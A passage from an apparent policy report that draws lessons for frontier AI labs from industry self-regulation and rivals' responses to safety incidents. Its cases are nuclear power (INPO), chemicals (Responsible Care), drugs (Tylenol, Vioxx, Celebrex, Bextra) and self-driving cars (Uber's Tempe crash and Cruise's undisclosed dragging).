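For serious events, INPO also recommends what the other plants should do. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO told other plants to discuss the case with all their managers and supervisors, to periodically assess their own attitudes to safety, and to investigate any abnormal reading they could not readily explain. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every American plant carried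 out the recommendations and INPO's inspectors reviewed the work. In effect, the self-checks were compulsory. But INPO's regular inspections had not prevented the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

Those inspections take place about every two years. A team of 15 to 20 people, including employees of other utilities, watches operators handle emergencies in a simulator, examines maintenance and engineering, and judges whether managers put safety first. INPO deliberately sets its standards above the NRC's minimum. It grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety) and gives the grade privately to the company's chief executive. But Rees describes an annual meeting at which the chief executives also saw one another's grades, so those whose plants had done badly had to face the people whose businesses they endangered.

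If a company does not respond, the head of INPO takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company, which it had never needed to do by 2007. A suspended company would struggle to get insurance, and the industry's collective insurer already reads the inspection reports for anything that affects whether it can cover a plant. The NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", has stronger powers. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

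INPO also expects members not to use what they learn through it for commercial advantage, which rules out using a competitor's inspection report to disparage that competitor. Members try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits and do not exchange cost or marketing data that would help them compete. The arrangement survived deregulation, when some utilities began competing to sell electricity.

### Plant performance and secret reports

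American reactors have run far better since INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical plant generated 63% of what it could have produced at constant full power, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91%, according to INPO, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

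It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) mentions 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every operator had joined, so nobody could compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and crews gained experience with plants that had been new in the 1970s. INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

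Place also told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Many of the improvements INPO asks for therefore pay for themselves, which makes it easier to keep members cooperating. A club that only prevented very rare accidents could not offer its members these savings.

Critics most often object that INPO keeps its reports secret, so a plant can receive a grade of 4 without its neighbours finding out. Defenders reply that companies are more candid with inspectors when the findings will not appear in newspapers or in court, and that the public can read the inspection reports that the NRC publishes. INPO also encourages plants to let NRC staff read its evaluations, and it must make sure the NRC learns of any defect that the law requires a company to report.

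This defence depends on the NRC continuing to inspect plants thoroughly. In 2026 the agency planned to reduce its inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, justified the plan partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He described INPO's assessments as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the NRC inspects less because INPO inspects so thoroughly, people near a reactor will have less public information about it and still no access to INPO's private assessments.

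### Bhopal and the reputation commons

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The company's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." He had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but much of the public seems to have agreed with him. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In the industry's polls, people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

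King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) called a reputation that firms share in this way a *reputation commons*. A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody controls, such as an unregulated fishery. Each boat keeps all of its extra catch but bears only part of the damage to the stock, so together the boats take too many fish. Similarly, a chemical company that skimps on safety keeps the savings but shares the disgrace with its competitors. The problem arises when outsiders cannot judge firms separately, or find it easier to penalise them all. The American government, for example, charged all chemical producers for cleaning up toxic dumps because it could not tell which of them had contributed. Unlike a stock of fish, though, a reputation can recover if a trade association changes what people think, whether or not its members behave better.

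Jennifer Nash, writing for the National Academies, observed that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices but let companies set their own targets. Its section on pollution called for continuing reductions without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result.

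By 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short. It relied on meetings, embarrassment and offers of help, an approach one board member called "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it often restricts agreements among competitors to punish one another.

### Members' emissions and accidents

To test whether members improved anyway, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that American plants have had to report to the government since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, up to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol, and then calculated how each plant compared with similar ones:

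relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and, in the main analysis, improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Membership therefore does not seem to have sped up improvement and may have slowed it. King and Lenox suggest that some firms joined for protection from public pressure and then made less effort.

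Other possible explanations are that members reported their emissions more fully or had already made the cheapest improvements. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990, perhaps because the programme drew attention to them, while members kept to their old pace. A later estimate for 1988 to 2001 is worse for the programme, with participation raising a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside.

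The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that participation reduced accidents. Because safer companies might have been more likely to join, the study used only the differences in membership that came from regulatory pressure over pollution, which should not affect accidents directly. If both sets of results are right, members had fewer of the sudden accidents that make national news but did less about routine emissions, which seldom do. That would make sense for a programme meant to protect a reputation.

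### The effect on rivals' share prices

Barnett and King examined whether Responsible Care protected the industry. For 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, all with at least one injury or death, they calculated the abnormal returns of other companies with chemical operations over the following five days. Before Bhopal, the average accident cost other firms in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible afterwards.

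After the programme began, an accident at a member company did less harm to the rest of the industry. But members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident, so companies that stayed outside benefited without doing any of the work. Barnett and King think openness explains the reduced harm. Members gave thousands of plant tours and helped one another respond to accidents, and a city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears. The researchers did not measure how much members communicated, though. They found no sign that investors were merely forgetting Bhopal, but they had no second industry for comparison, so some other change in the 1990s could have produced the same pattern.

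Together with the emissions data, these results suggest that a club can restore an industry's standing without making its members cleaner. The accident data also fit a more favorable explanation, that investors worried less because members' plants had become safer. Fewer accidents alone would not explain why each one did less damage to other companies, but investors may have stopped treating a single accident as a sign of more to come.

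### Outside certification from 2005

By 2002, Responsible Care required little that the law did not. Quality Digest reported in 2006 that only 25% of the programme went beyond regulation, down from 87% in 1988. King and Lenox's findings had also embarrassed the industry. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recalls that the industry resisted at first, then changed the programme's leadership, introduced outside verification and designed a system for disciplining members. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an outside auditor.

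King thought the early effects were positive, but later studies are less encouraging. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compares 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010. On average, certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* covers 821 plants over the same years and reports no discernible average effect on emissions.

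Serious accidents are rare, so the first study could have missed a modest improvement. The emissions result is harder to dismiss because plants produce emissions all the time. An auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without checking whether it pollutes less. The designers of the planned AI standards body will have to decide whether their auditors should check management systems or results.

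### Comparing the two clubs

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|
| What the standards cover | How well each plant performs | Management practices, with targets set by each firm |
| Who checks | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | The firm itself |
| What happens to laggards | Pressure from other chief executives, trouble with insurance, action by the NRC | Embarrassment, offers of help and, in principle, expulsion |
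| Members | Every operator, 27 companies in 2007 | About 180 companies, with most chemical firms outside |

King and Lenox concluded from the contrast that an industry club may need well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties. Two cases cannot establish this, because INPO had other advantages. Its members were fewer and competed less, and a single meltdown could have ended their whole business. The measures of success also differ, since nobody has compared INPO's members with a control group or judged chemical plants by how reliably they run. Frontier labs are few, like reactor operators, but they compete for the same customers, like chemical companies, so neither club is a close model for them.

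The 2005 change is closer to a fair test because it altered one club while the industry stayed the same. Outside certification made no measurable difference in that club on average, so having an auditor was probably not the main reason for INPO's success. INPO's inspectors assessed results, and an insurer and a regulator could act on their findings.

Nuclear power may soon allow a better comparison, because dozens of companies now want to build new types of reactor. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. TerraPower, which was not among the nine, joined INPO itself in July, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced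 reactor company to join INPO* (2026). If other newcomers run commercial reactors without joining, researchers will be able to compare members with non-members for the first time. INPO's members will then also be exposed to the consequences of accidents at companies they cannot inspect.

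## Pharmaceuticals from 1982: rivals' gains, class-wide doubts and compulsory reporting

When a drug company's product fails, its rivals compete for its customers, sometimes within a day. Companies learn much of what they know about each other's safety problems through a regulator, because the law requires them to report those problems. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, monitors their side effects and can require new warnings on a whole group of similar drugs.

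### The Tylenol poisonings

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982) estimated that Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol (acetaminophen), had earned Johnson & Johnson 15% to 20% of its profits in 1981. The company recalled 31 million bottles on 5 October. According to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022), Tylenol's market share fell from 37% to 7% and later recovered to 30%.

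The Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*, written after a second poisoning in 1986, recalls that the makers of Anacin-3 and Datril, the other well-known acetaminophen brands, held back only briefly before launching campaigns about safety. Both reported some gains. But Johnson & Johnson spent more than $100 million on publicity, coupons, a telephone hotline and tamper-resistant packaging, and Tylenol regained the market lead. In 1986 the company's chairman, James Burke, said that capsules were not the only products at risk. Union Carbide's chairman had made a similar argument about Bhopal, but Burke had a better case because a poisoner could have chosen almost any brand.

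*The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital* (Mitchell, 1989) found that Johnson & Johnson's stock-market losses far exceeded both its direct costs and the losses it shared with other painkiller producers. Mitchell took this as support for the theory that a brand name works like a deposit. Customers pay extra for a name they trust, and the company forfeits that income if the product harms them. Later poisonings of less valuable brands caused no significant losses, which fits the theory because those brands had less to forfeit.

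Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992), in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices*, estimate that Johnson & Johnson lost 29% of its share value, or $2.31 billion, after the poisonings. The shares of 28 other drug companies fell only later, when the government was preparing stricter packaging rules for all over-the-counter medicines. These companies lost an average of $310 million each, or about $8.68 billion in total, nearly four times Johnson & Johnson's loss.

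The estimate is large for the cost of seals and caps. Investors may have expected further regulation, or the estimate may include unrelated bad news, since regulators take much longer to write a rule than newspapers take to report a poisoning. If the result is right, most of the contagion effect came from expected government action. Customers who gave up Tylenol could still buy a rival's painkiller, but every manufacturer had to change its packaging. Congress also made tampering with consumer products a federal crime in 1983, according to the ABA Journal.

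### Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra

The Tylenol poisoner came from outside the industry, whereas Vioxx was itself dangerous, and competitors sold drugs that worked in the same way. Vioxx was a COX-2 inhibitor, a class of painkillers designed to relieve arthritis with less stomach damage than older drugs such as ibuprofen. Merck earned $2.5 billion from it in 2003. Pfizer sold two drugs of the same class, Celebrex and the newer Bextra.

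Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial found that the drug roughly doubled patients' risk of serious heart problems and strokes compared with a placebo. According to an internal FDA memo, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005), the difference appeared only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, thought the company could have kept selling Vioxx with a new label but considered withdrawal the responsible choice because patients had alternatives. KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* reports that Merck's shares fell by 27% on the day of the withdrawal.

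Pfizer's shares rose 42 cents, or about 1.4%, to $30.60. Analysts disagreed about whether Pfizer's drugs would gain Vioxx's patients or be discredited along with it, according to a news report reproduced by the law firm Kline & Specter (2024).

The next day Pfizer issued a press release to set Celebrex apart. "Each Cox-2 inhibitor has a distinct chemical structure," said Joe Feczko, its head of development, who did not expect the drugs to have the same side effects. The release cited three ongoing long-term trials, with more than 6,000 patients, that had shown no significant safety problems. It also cited a study in which patients on Celebrex had fewer heart attacks and sudden deaths than patients on high doses of Vioxx. Pfizer had also begun contacting wholesalers and pharmacy chains to assure them that it had enough Celebrex to meet demand. Pfizer was both distancing Celebrex from Vioxx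 and promoting it, while to some extent disparaging a drug that was no longer on the market.

Pfizer gained at first. In the last quarter of 2004, sales of Celebrex were 24% higher than a year earlier and sales of Bextra 57% higher, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Pfizer COX-2s help boost 2004 profits*. But by 22 October the European Medicines Agency had reminded doctors that all COX-2 drugs in Europe already carried warnings about the heart, and it later reviewed the whole class.

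On 17 December Pfizer announced that one of the three trials it had cited in October had found a cardiovascular risk. The National Cancer Institute was running the trial to test whether Celebrex prevented growths in the bowel. The Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's *Pfizer Releases Statement on Cardiovascular Safety of Celecoxib (Celebrex)* reports that the trial's independent safety board found about 2.5 times as many major cardiovascular events among patients on Celebrex as among those on a placebo. The investigators stopped giving patients the drug. On the same day, the New England Journal of Medicine published a letter in which cardiologists advised doctors not to prescribe Bextra. Pfizer's shares fell by 11.1%, according to the NZ Herald, about eight times their percentage gain on the day of Merck's announcement.

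Pfizer's gain from the withdrawal of Vioxx lasted eleven weeks. The company kept Celebrex on sale, but Agovino (2004) reported in *Stock falls on Celebrex news* that the FDA was advising doctors to consider other drugs.

In February 2005 a panel of outside advisers told the FDA that all three drugs, including Vioxx, could stay on the market with strong warnings. In early April Pfizer told analysts that sales of COX-2 drugs were stabilising. Pink Sheet's *FDA's COX-2 Safety Plan* noted that two days later the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, and Pfizer suspended sales. Bextra also caused rare but life-threatening skin reactions, and nobody had shown any advantage over other painkillers.

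In their memo, Jenkins and Seligman rejected the distinction Pfizer had relied on in October. The evidence did not allow anyone to rank the three COX-2 drugs by heart risk. It also did not clearly show that these drugs were worse than the older painkillers, which nobody had tested against a placebo for long enough. The officials therefore recommended a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, for every prescription drug in the wider family. They also wanted makers of the older drugs to search their own trial records for signs of heart risk and send the results to the FDA.

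The FDA then sent every manufacturer proposed wording for the new labels, according to its web page on these painkillers. With class labelling, no company has to be the first to admit a danger while its competitors stay silent. It can be unfair to a company whose drug is safer, though that company has a reason to prove it. Curt Furberg, an FDA adviser, expected the warnings to prompt companies to run new studies of their products, according to California Healthline's *Pfizer Suspends Sales of Bextra Amid Broader Efforts by FDA*.

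In the last quarter of 2005, Celebrex brought in $472 million, 53% less than a year earlier, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Pfizer announces fourth-quarter and full-year results*. That fall exaggerates the damage because the earlier figure included sales to patients gained from Vioxx. Sales had risen 24% the year before, so the fall left them about 42% below their level in the last quarter of 2003. The loss was not permanent, and by early 2006 Pfizer was counting on Celebrex to grow again.

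Some evidence supported Pfizer's statement in October. A nearly identical trial found almost no extra risk from Celebrex, and so did a third trial in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. But Wolfe (2005), in *Bextra Ban a Good Step, But FDA Should Pull Celebrex Too*, pointed to an unpublished study, finished in 2000, that had indicated a raised cardiac risk. Pfizer told the public its drug was different while the trials that could settle the matter were still running. A frontier lab that distances itself from a rival's incident before it finishes checking its own models takes a similar risk.

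### Investors and patients after other withdrawals

Vioxx is one case, and studies of many drug failures disagree about what usually happens to competitors. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, studied the drugs recalled shortly before Congress tightened American drug law in 1962. Announcements of dangerous side effects lowered share prices across the industry, but they did not reduce sales of other drugs or the share prices of European companies with little American business. In the 1970s and 1980s, only the maker of a recalled drug lost value. Dranove and Olsen concluded that investors in the early 1960s had foreseen expensive new testing rules. Their finding matches the Tylenol result.

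Other studies found both losses and gains for rivals. *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* (Cawley and Rizzo, 2005) cites Jarrell and Peltzman's finding that rivals lost 1% on average around bad news about drugs withdrawn between 1974 and 1982. It also cites *Wealth Effect of Drug Withdrawals on Firms and Their Competitors* (Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda, 2002), which found that competitors' shares had risen significantly five days after withdrawals between 1966 and 1998. Ahmed and colleagues also found that a company lost less when many firms withdrew the same type of drug.

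Share prices record what investors expect, so Cawley and Rizzo turned to patients. They set out the condition for the remaining drugs in a class to gain users:

N₁(1 − x) > N₂y + N₃z

N₁ is the number of people taking the withdrawn drug, and x is the share of them who give up the whole class. N₂ is the number taking the remaining drugs, and y is the extra share of them who quit because of the news. N₃ is the number of people not yet taking any drug in the class, and z is the drop in the share of them who start. Suppose 100 people take the withdrawn drug and 60 of them give up the class, so the remaining drugs gain 40. If those drugs have 1,000 users, of whom an extra 3% quit, and 20 potential new patients stay away, they lose 50. The failure of even a minor drug can therefore hurt its competitors, for the same reason that the smallest lab's failure did in the invented market of three.

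Cawley and Rizzo studied seven drugs withdrawn from six classes, using a national survey of American households from 1996 to 2002. The last column below compares the odds that a person used one of the remaining drugs a year after the withdrawal with the odds in the year before.

| Condition | Withdrawn drug | Its share of the market | Change in odds of using a remaining drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Propulsid | 57.7% | +54% |
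| Obesity | Pondimin and Redux | 46.9% | −33% |
| Irritable bowel syndrome | Lotronex | 8.1% | −32% |
| High cholesterol | Baycol | 4.7% | +52% |
| Pain | Duract | 1.2% | −11% |
| High blood pressure | Posicor | 0.3% | −4% (not significant) |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the study had no comparable class without a withdrawal. Use of heartburn and cholesterol drugs was already rising. The odds of using the remaining pain drugs were down 32% after three years, but Duract was surely too small to have caused all of that decline. One of the remaining obesity drugs had often been taken in combination with the withdrawn ones, so it lost users who had taken both. The paper's abstract concludes that competitors gained overall, but its results show that they lost use in more classes than they gained it. The Merck Company Foundation paid for the research. Of 79 people who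 were taking a withdrawn drug, 71% did not switch to another drug in its class. This evidence is more direct and, although the group is small, it suggests that competitors cannot count on gaining a failed rival's customers.

Companies seem to expect such losses. *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls* (Bala, Bhardwaj and Chintagunta, 2017) describes how a recall changes what doctors and patients think of a whole category, so competitors often have to defend the category in their marketing.

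### What drug companies do after a rival's trial fails

A drug company that takes a rival's failure seriously may stop a project of its own. This offers a rare chance to observe whether companies learn from such failures, which sales and share prices do not show. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed more than 10,000 projects between 1997 and 2014 in phase II, the stage at which a company first seriously tests whether a drug works in patients. It separated failures by whether the rival's drug treated the same disease as the company's own and whether it acted on the same biological target in the same way.

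He estimated how news of a rival drug's failure changed the rate at which companies abandoned their own projects over the following six months. If the two drugs targeted the same disease through the same mechanism, the rate more than doubled (the coefficient was 0.739, which multiplies the rate by e^0.739, or about 2.09). If they shared only the mechanism, the rate rose by 17%. If they shared only the disease, the rate did not change significantly on average, although companies in less crowded markets became more likely to continue.

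The result is striking because the closest competitors had the most to gain commercially by continuing. In 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, citing epacadostat's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another similar drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Krieger explains the pattern with a simple model of how a company estimates its chance of success, p:

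p = u × public signal + (1 − u) × private signal

Here u is the company's uncertainty about its own drug, between 0 and 1. Early in development u is high, so a rival's failure matters a lot. As the company gathers its own results, u falls and outside news matters less. Accordingly, companies with drugs in phase III, the final stage of testing, did not react to rivals' failures in phase II. This is sensible if their own results are good, but it could make a company too confident in its own tests.

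Two similar drugs might also fail independently at about the same time, which would look like learning. Krieger found much the same effect among young projects, which were unlikely to have results of their own yet, and when he excluded projects near the end of their trials. He estimated that this learning led companies to stop 129 more projects and redirected more than $2 billion in research spending. He could not tell whether each decision to stop was right, and some companies may have abandoned drugs that would have worked.

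A failure can also encourage competitors to invest. Stern's *Product Recalls and New Product Development* found that a competitor's recall speeds up a medical-device firm's development of new products. A recall may leave a gap in the market without casting doubt on the technology, whereas a failed trial often suggests that the underlying idea is wrong.

### What companies must disclose and what they can keep secret

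Drug companies could learn all this without trusting each other, because they must register most clinical trials in a public database before the trials begin, and they usually tell investors when a project ends. Competitors know which trials are under way and learn when many of them stop. The reasons are harder to learn. Krieger notes that companies need not publish their detailed findings and may take years to do so.

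Once a drug is on sale, a manufacturer that learns of a serious side effect not listed on the label has 15 days to report it to the FDA, even if it doubts that the drug was responsible. A report is not an admission of fault. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes data from the reports in an online database that identifies the drug but not the patient, so competitors, journalists and lawyers can search it. Unlike NASA's aviation system, the drug system does not need to hide which company is involved, because companies are required to report. New laws on AI incidents also require the labs they cover to report.

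The database is good for detecting rare and unusual harms, such as Bextra's skin reactions, but much worse for detecting an increase in something common. Many elderly people with arthritis have heart attacks whatever they take, so a doctor has little reason to blame the painkiller. The reports also do not show how many people took the drug without harm. The danger of Vioxx and Celebrex was exposed only by trials with a placebo group.

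American rules also limit how companies can exploit a rival's failure. Bradford (2006) explains that advertisements for prescription drugs must not be false or misleading. FDA regulations apply this rule to comparisons, so a company may not advertise its drug as safer than another without substantial evidence, which usually means trials that compare the two directly. Such trials are expensive, and for most pairs of drugs nobody has run them. The Federal Trade Commission regulates advertising for over-the-counter medicines under more general rules, so the makers of Anacin-3 and Datril had more freedom in 1982 than Pfizer's advertisers had in 2004.

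Until recently, secrecy was greatest for drugs that the FDA had refused to approve. The agency explains each refusal to the applicant in a complete response letter, and for decades it treated most of these letters as confidential. Companies could describe a rejection in their own words, and FDA researchers reported in 2015 that their announcements left out about 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. A competitor could therefore repeat an experiment that the FDA already knew was dangerous, putting its trial volunteers at risk.

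In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, all about drugs it later approved. That September it added 89 more, including letters about products it had not approved, and said it would release new ones promptly after sending them to companies. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing the letters. The letters about unapproved products matter more to competitors because they cover problems that applicants had not overcome. Companies can object that rivals will benefit from research they did not pay for, which may discourage firms from being the first to try a new approach. Krieger's results suggest a partial answer. Companies were more willing to test risky drugs when more competitors were working on the same mechanism, apparently because they expected to learn from one another's results.

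## Self-driving cars from 2018: public comparison and compulsory crash data

Self-driving cars are probably the closest precedent for frontier AI. A few companies have spent billions of dollars on a new technology, and much of the public cannot tell one company's software from another's. The companies also need government permission to run their cars on public roads, so they can lose permits as well as customers after a rival's crash. Since 2021 an American regulator has required them to report their crashes and has published reports that name each company.

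### What rivals said after Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was there to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone. Uber suspended its tests during the investigation.

Some rivals commented long before the investigators finished. Six days after the crash, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, was asked about it at a convention of car dealers in Las Vegas. In a situation like the one in Tempe, he said, "We have a lot of confidence that our technology would be robust," according to Transport Topics' *Waymo CEO Krafcik Has 'A Lot of Confidence'*. *CEO says Waymo dedicated to safe self-driving technology* (2018) reports that he was taking questions, so he may not have planned the comparison. KTAR, a Phoenix radio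 station, quoted him as calling the day of the crash "a very sad day" for Waymo, because the car had represented the whole field. Waymo was already carrying passengers in Arizona without safety drivers, the Los Angeles Times (2018) noted, so it had a lot to lose if people came to fear all self-driving cars.

Krafcik offered no evidence for his claim. Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary that makes camera systems for cars, did publish a test. *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* (Shashua, 2018) describes how the company played the police video of the crash on a screen, filmed the screen and ran its standard driver-assistance software on the footage. The software detected Herzberg and her bicycle about one second before the impact. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, argued that newcomers could not skip the years of work his company had put into rare situations. He also warned that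 more crashes could damage "already fragile consumer trust" and provoke regulation, and invited carmakers, technology companies and regulators to discuss how to show that a self-driving car is safe.

The test was less impressive than it sounded. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 18 metres in a second and needs about 20 to stop on a dry road, even if it brakes hard immediately. A car that first detected Herzberg one second before reaching her would probably still have hit her, although more slowly. Shashua pointed out that filming a screen loses detail, so the software might have done better in a real car, but the test could not show this. BloombergQuint's *The Autonomous-Car Company That's Selling Safety First* (2018) describes such talk about safety as central to his marketing. A month after the crash, he told its reporter that Uber and its main competitors, Waymo above all, were "making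 something that kind of works".

After the Uber crash, Toyota paused its tests on American public roads so that its drivers could "emotionally process this tragedy", according to a statement quoted in *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death*. Nvidia, which supplied chips for Uber's cars, also suspended its tests and wanted to learn more about the crash before resuming (The Drive, *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash*). Ford and General Motors told reporters that their programmes would continue unchanged (Gardner Business Media, *Toyota Suspends U.S. Tests of Self-Driving Cars*).

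| Company | Response to the crash | Type of reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Expressed confidence that its cars could have handled the situation | Distancing, with some implied disparagement |
| Mobileye | Published a test of its own software and criticised newcomers | Disparagement, with an invitation to discuss standards |
| Nvidia | Paused testing to learn more | Possibly a self-check |
| Toyota | Paused testing for its drivers' sake | None of the four |
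| Ford and General Motors | Continued testing | None visible |

Nvidia had the clearest reason to check its own technology for faults, because the car used its chips. Toyota's pause was considerate towards its drivers, but the company did not say it was checking its software.

### What the NTSB investigation made public

In November 2019, the NTSB, which investigates serious road accidents as well as air crashes, published lessons from the crash that none of these companies had given their rivals. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains that Uber's car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, much earlier than Mobileye's software had in its test. But the car classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. Shashua had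 been right that classification is difficult, but the investigators also found faults that he could not have seen in a video.

Uber's system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and to rely on the safety driver instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber had cameras to check whether its drivers were paying attention but rarely looked at the recordings.

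The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as the source of several contributing failures. Competitors could read the analysis without asking Uber for it. Under American law, plaintiffs cannot use an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages, so companies have one less reason to resist an investigation.

At least one government acted on the crash before the report appeared. Officials in Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, told the investigators that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance they issued in July 2018. To test above 25 miles an hour, a company had to put a second person in the front of the car or give a single operator extra training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and all were using two people by late 2019. This is the best evidence that Uber's crash affected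 its rivals' practice, though some of the six may have used two people anyway, as Cruise did. Arizona, where Herzberg died, still had no comparable approval process.

### Cruise's crash and the missing twenty feet

By the summer of 2023, Cruise and Waymo were both running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

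Cruise later published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to investigate its conduct. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging on the morning after the crash, including some who were about to brief officials. In the meetings, Cruise played or tried to play a video of the whole event, but nobody mentioned the dragging. Poor internet connections probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. Cruise gave journalists a shorter video and did not correct its account to them after it learned more. Quinn Emanuel blamed a fixation on proving that the Nissan had caused the accident, according to Fortune (2024).

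Cruise also left the dragging out of a written crash report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and out of a second report ten days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* records that in November 2024 the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of doing so. It paid $500,000 and avoided prosecution on condition that it set up a compliance programme and cooperated with the government. NHTSA had separately fined it $1.5 million, according to KSFO.

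California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, in part because the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise then took all its cars off the road. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off 900 workers. In December 2024 General Motors gave up on driverless taxis (Fortune, 2025).

Hiding part of the crash appears to have done Cruise more harm than the crash itself. The software fault was serious, but Cruise corrected it and filed a recall the following month. Its permits were still in force three weeks after the crash, and Quinn Emanuel called their suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound". The criminal charge and both fines concerned what Cruise had reported. By comparison, Uber was testing again in Pittsburgh, with a state permit, nine months after its car killed someone.

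Cruise might have lasted only a few more years even if it had been frank about the crash. California had already asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet in August 2023, after earlier collisions. General Motors attributed its withdrawal to the time and money the business would still need and to growing competition. Uber sold its own self-driving unit in 2020 without any scandal over disclosure.

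### How rivals responded to Cruise

The contagion effect appeared on the day the DMV suspended Cruise's autonomous vehicles. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, used the suspension to renew the city's demand that the state reverse its approval of unlimited expansion for driverless taxis. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) objects to the expansion in general, including Waymo's.

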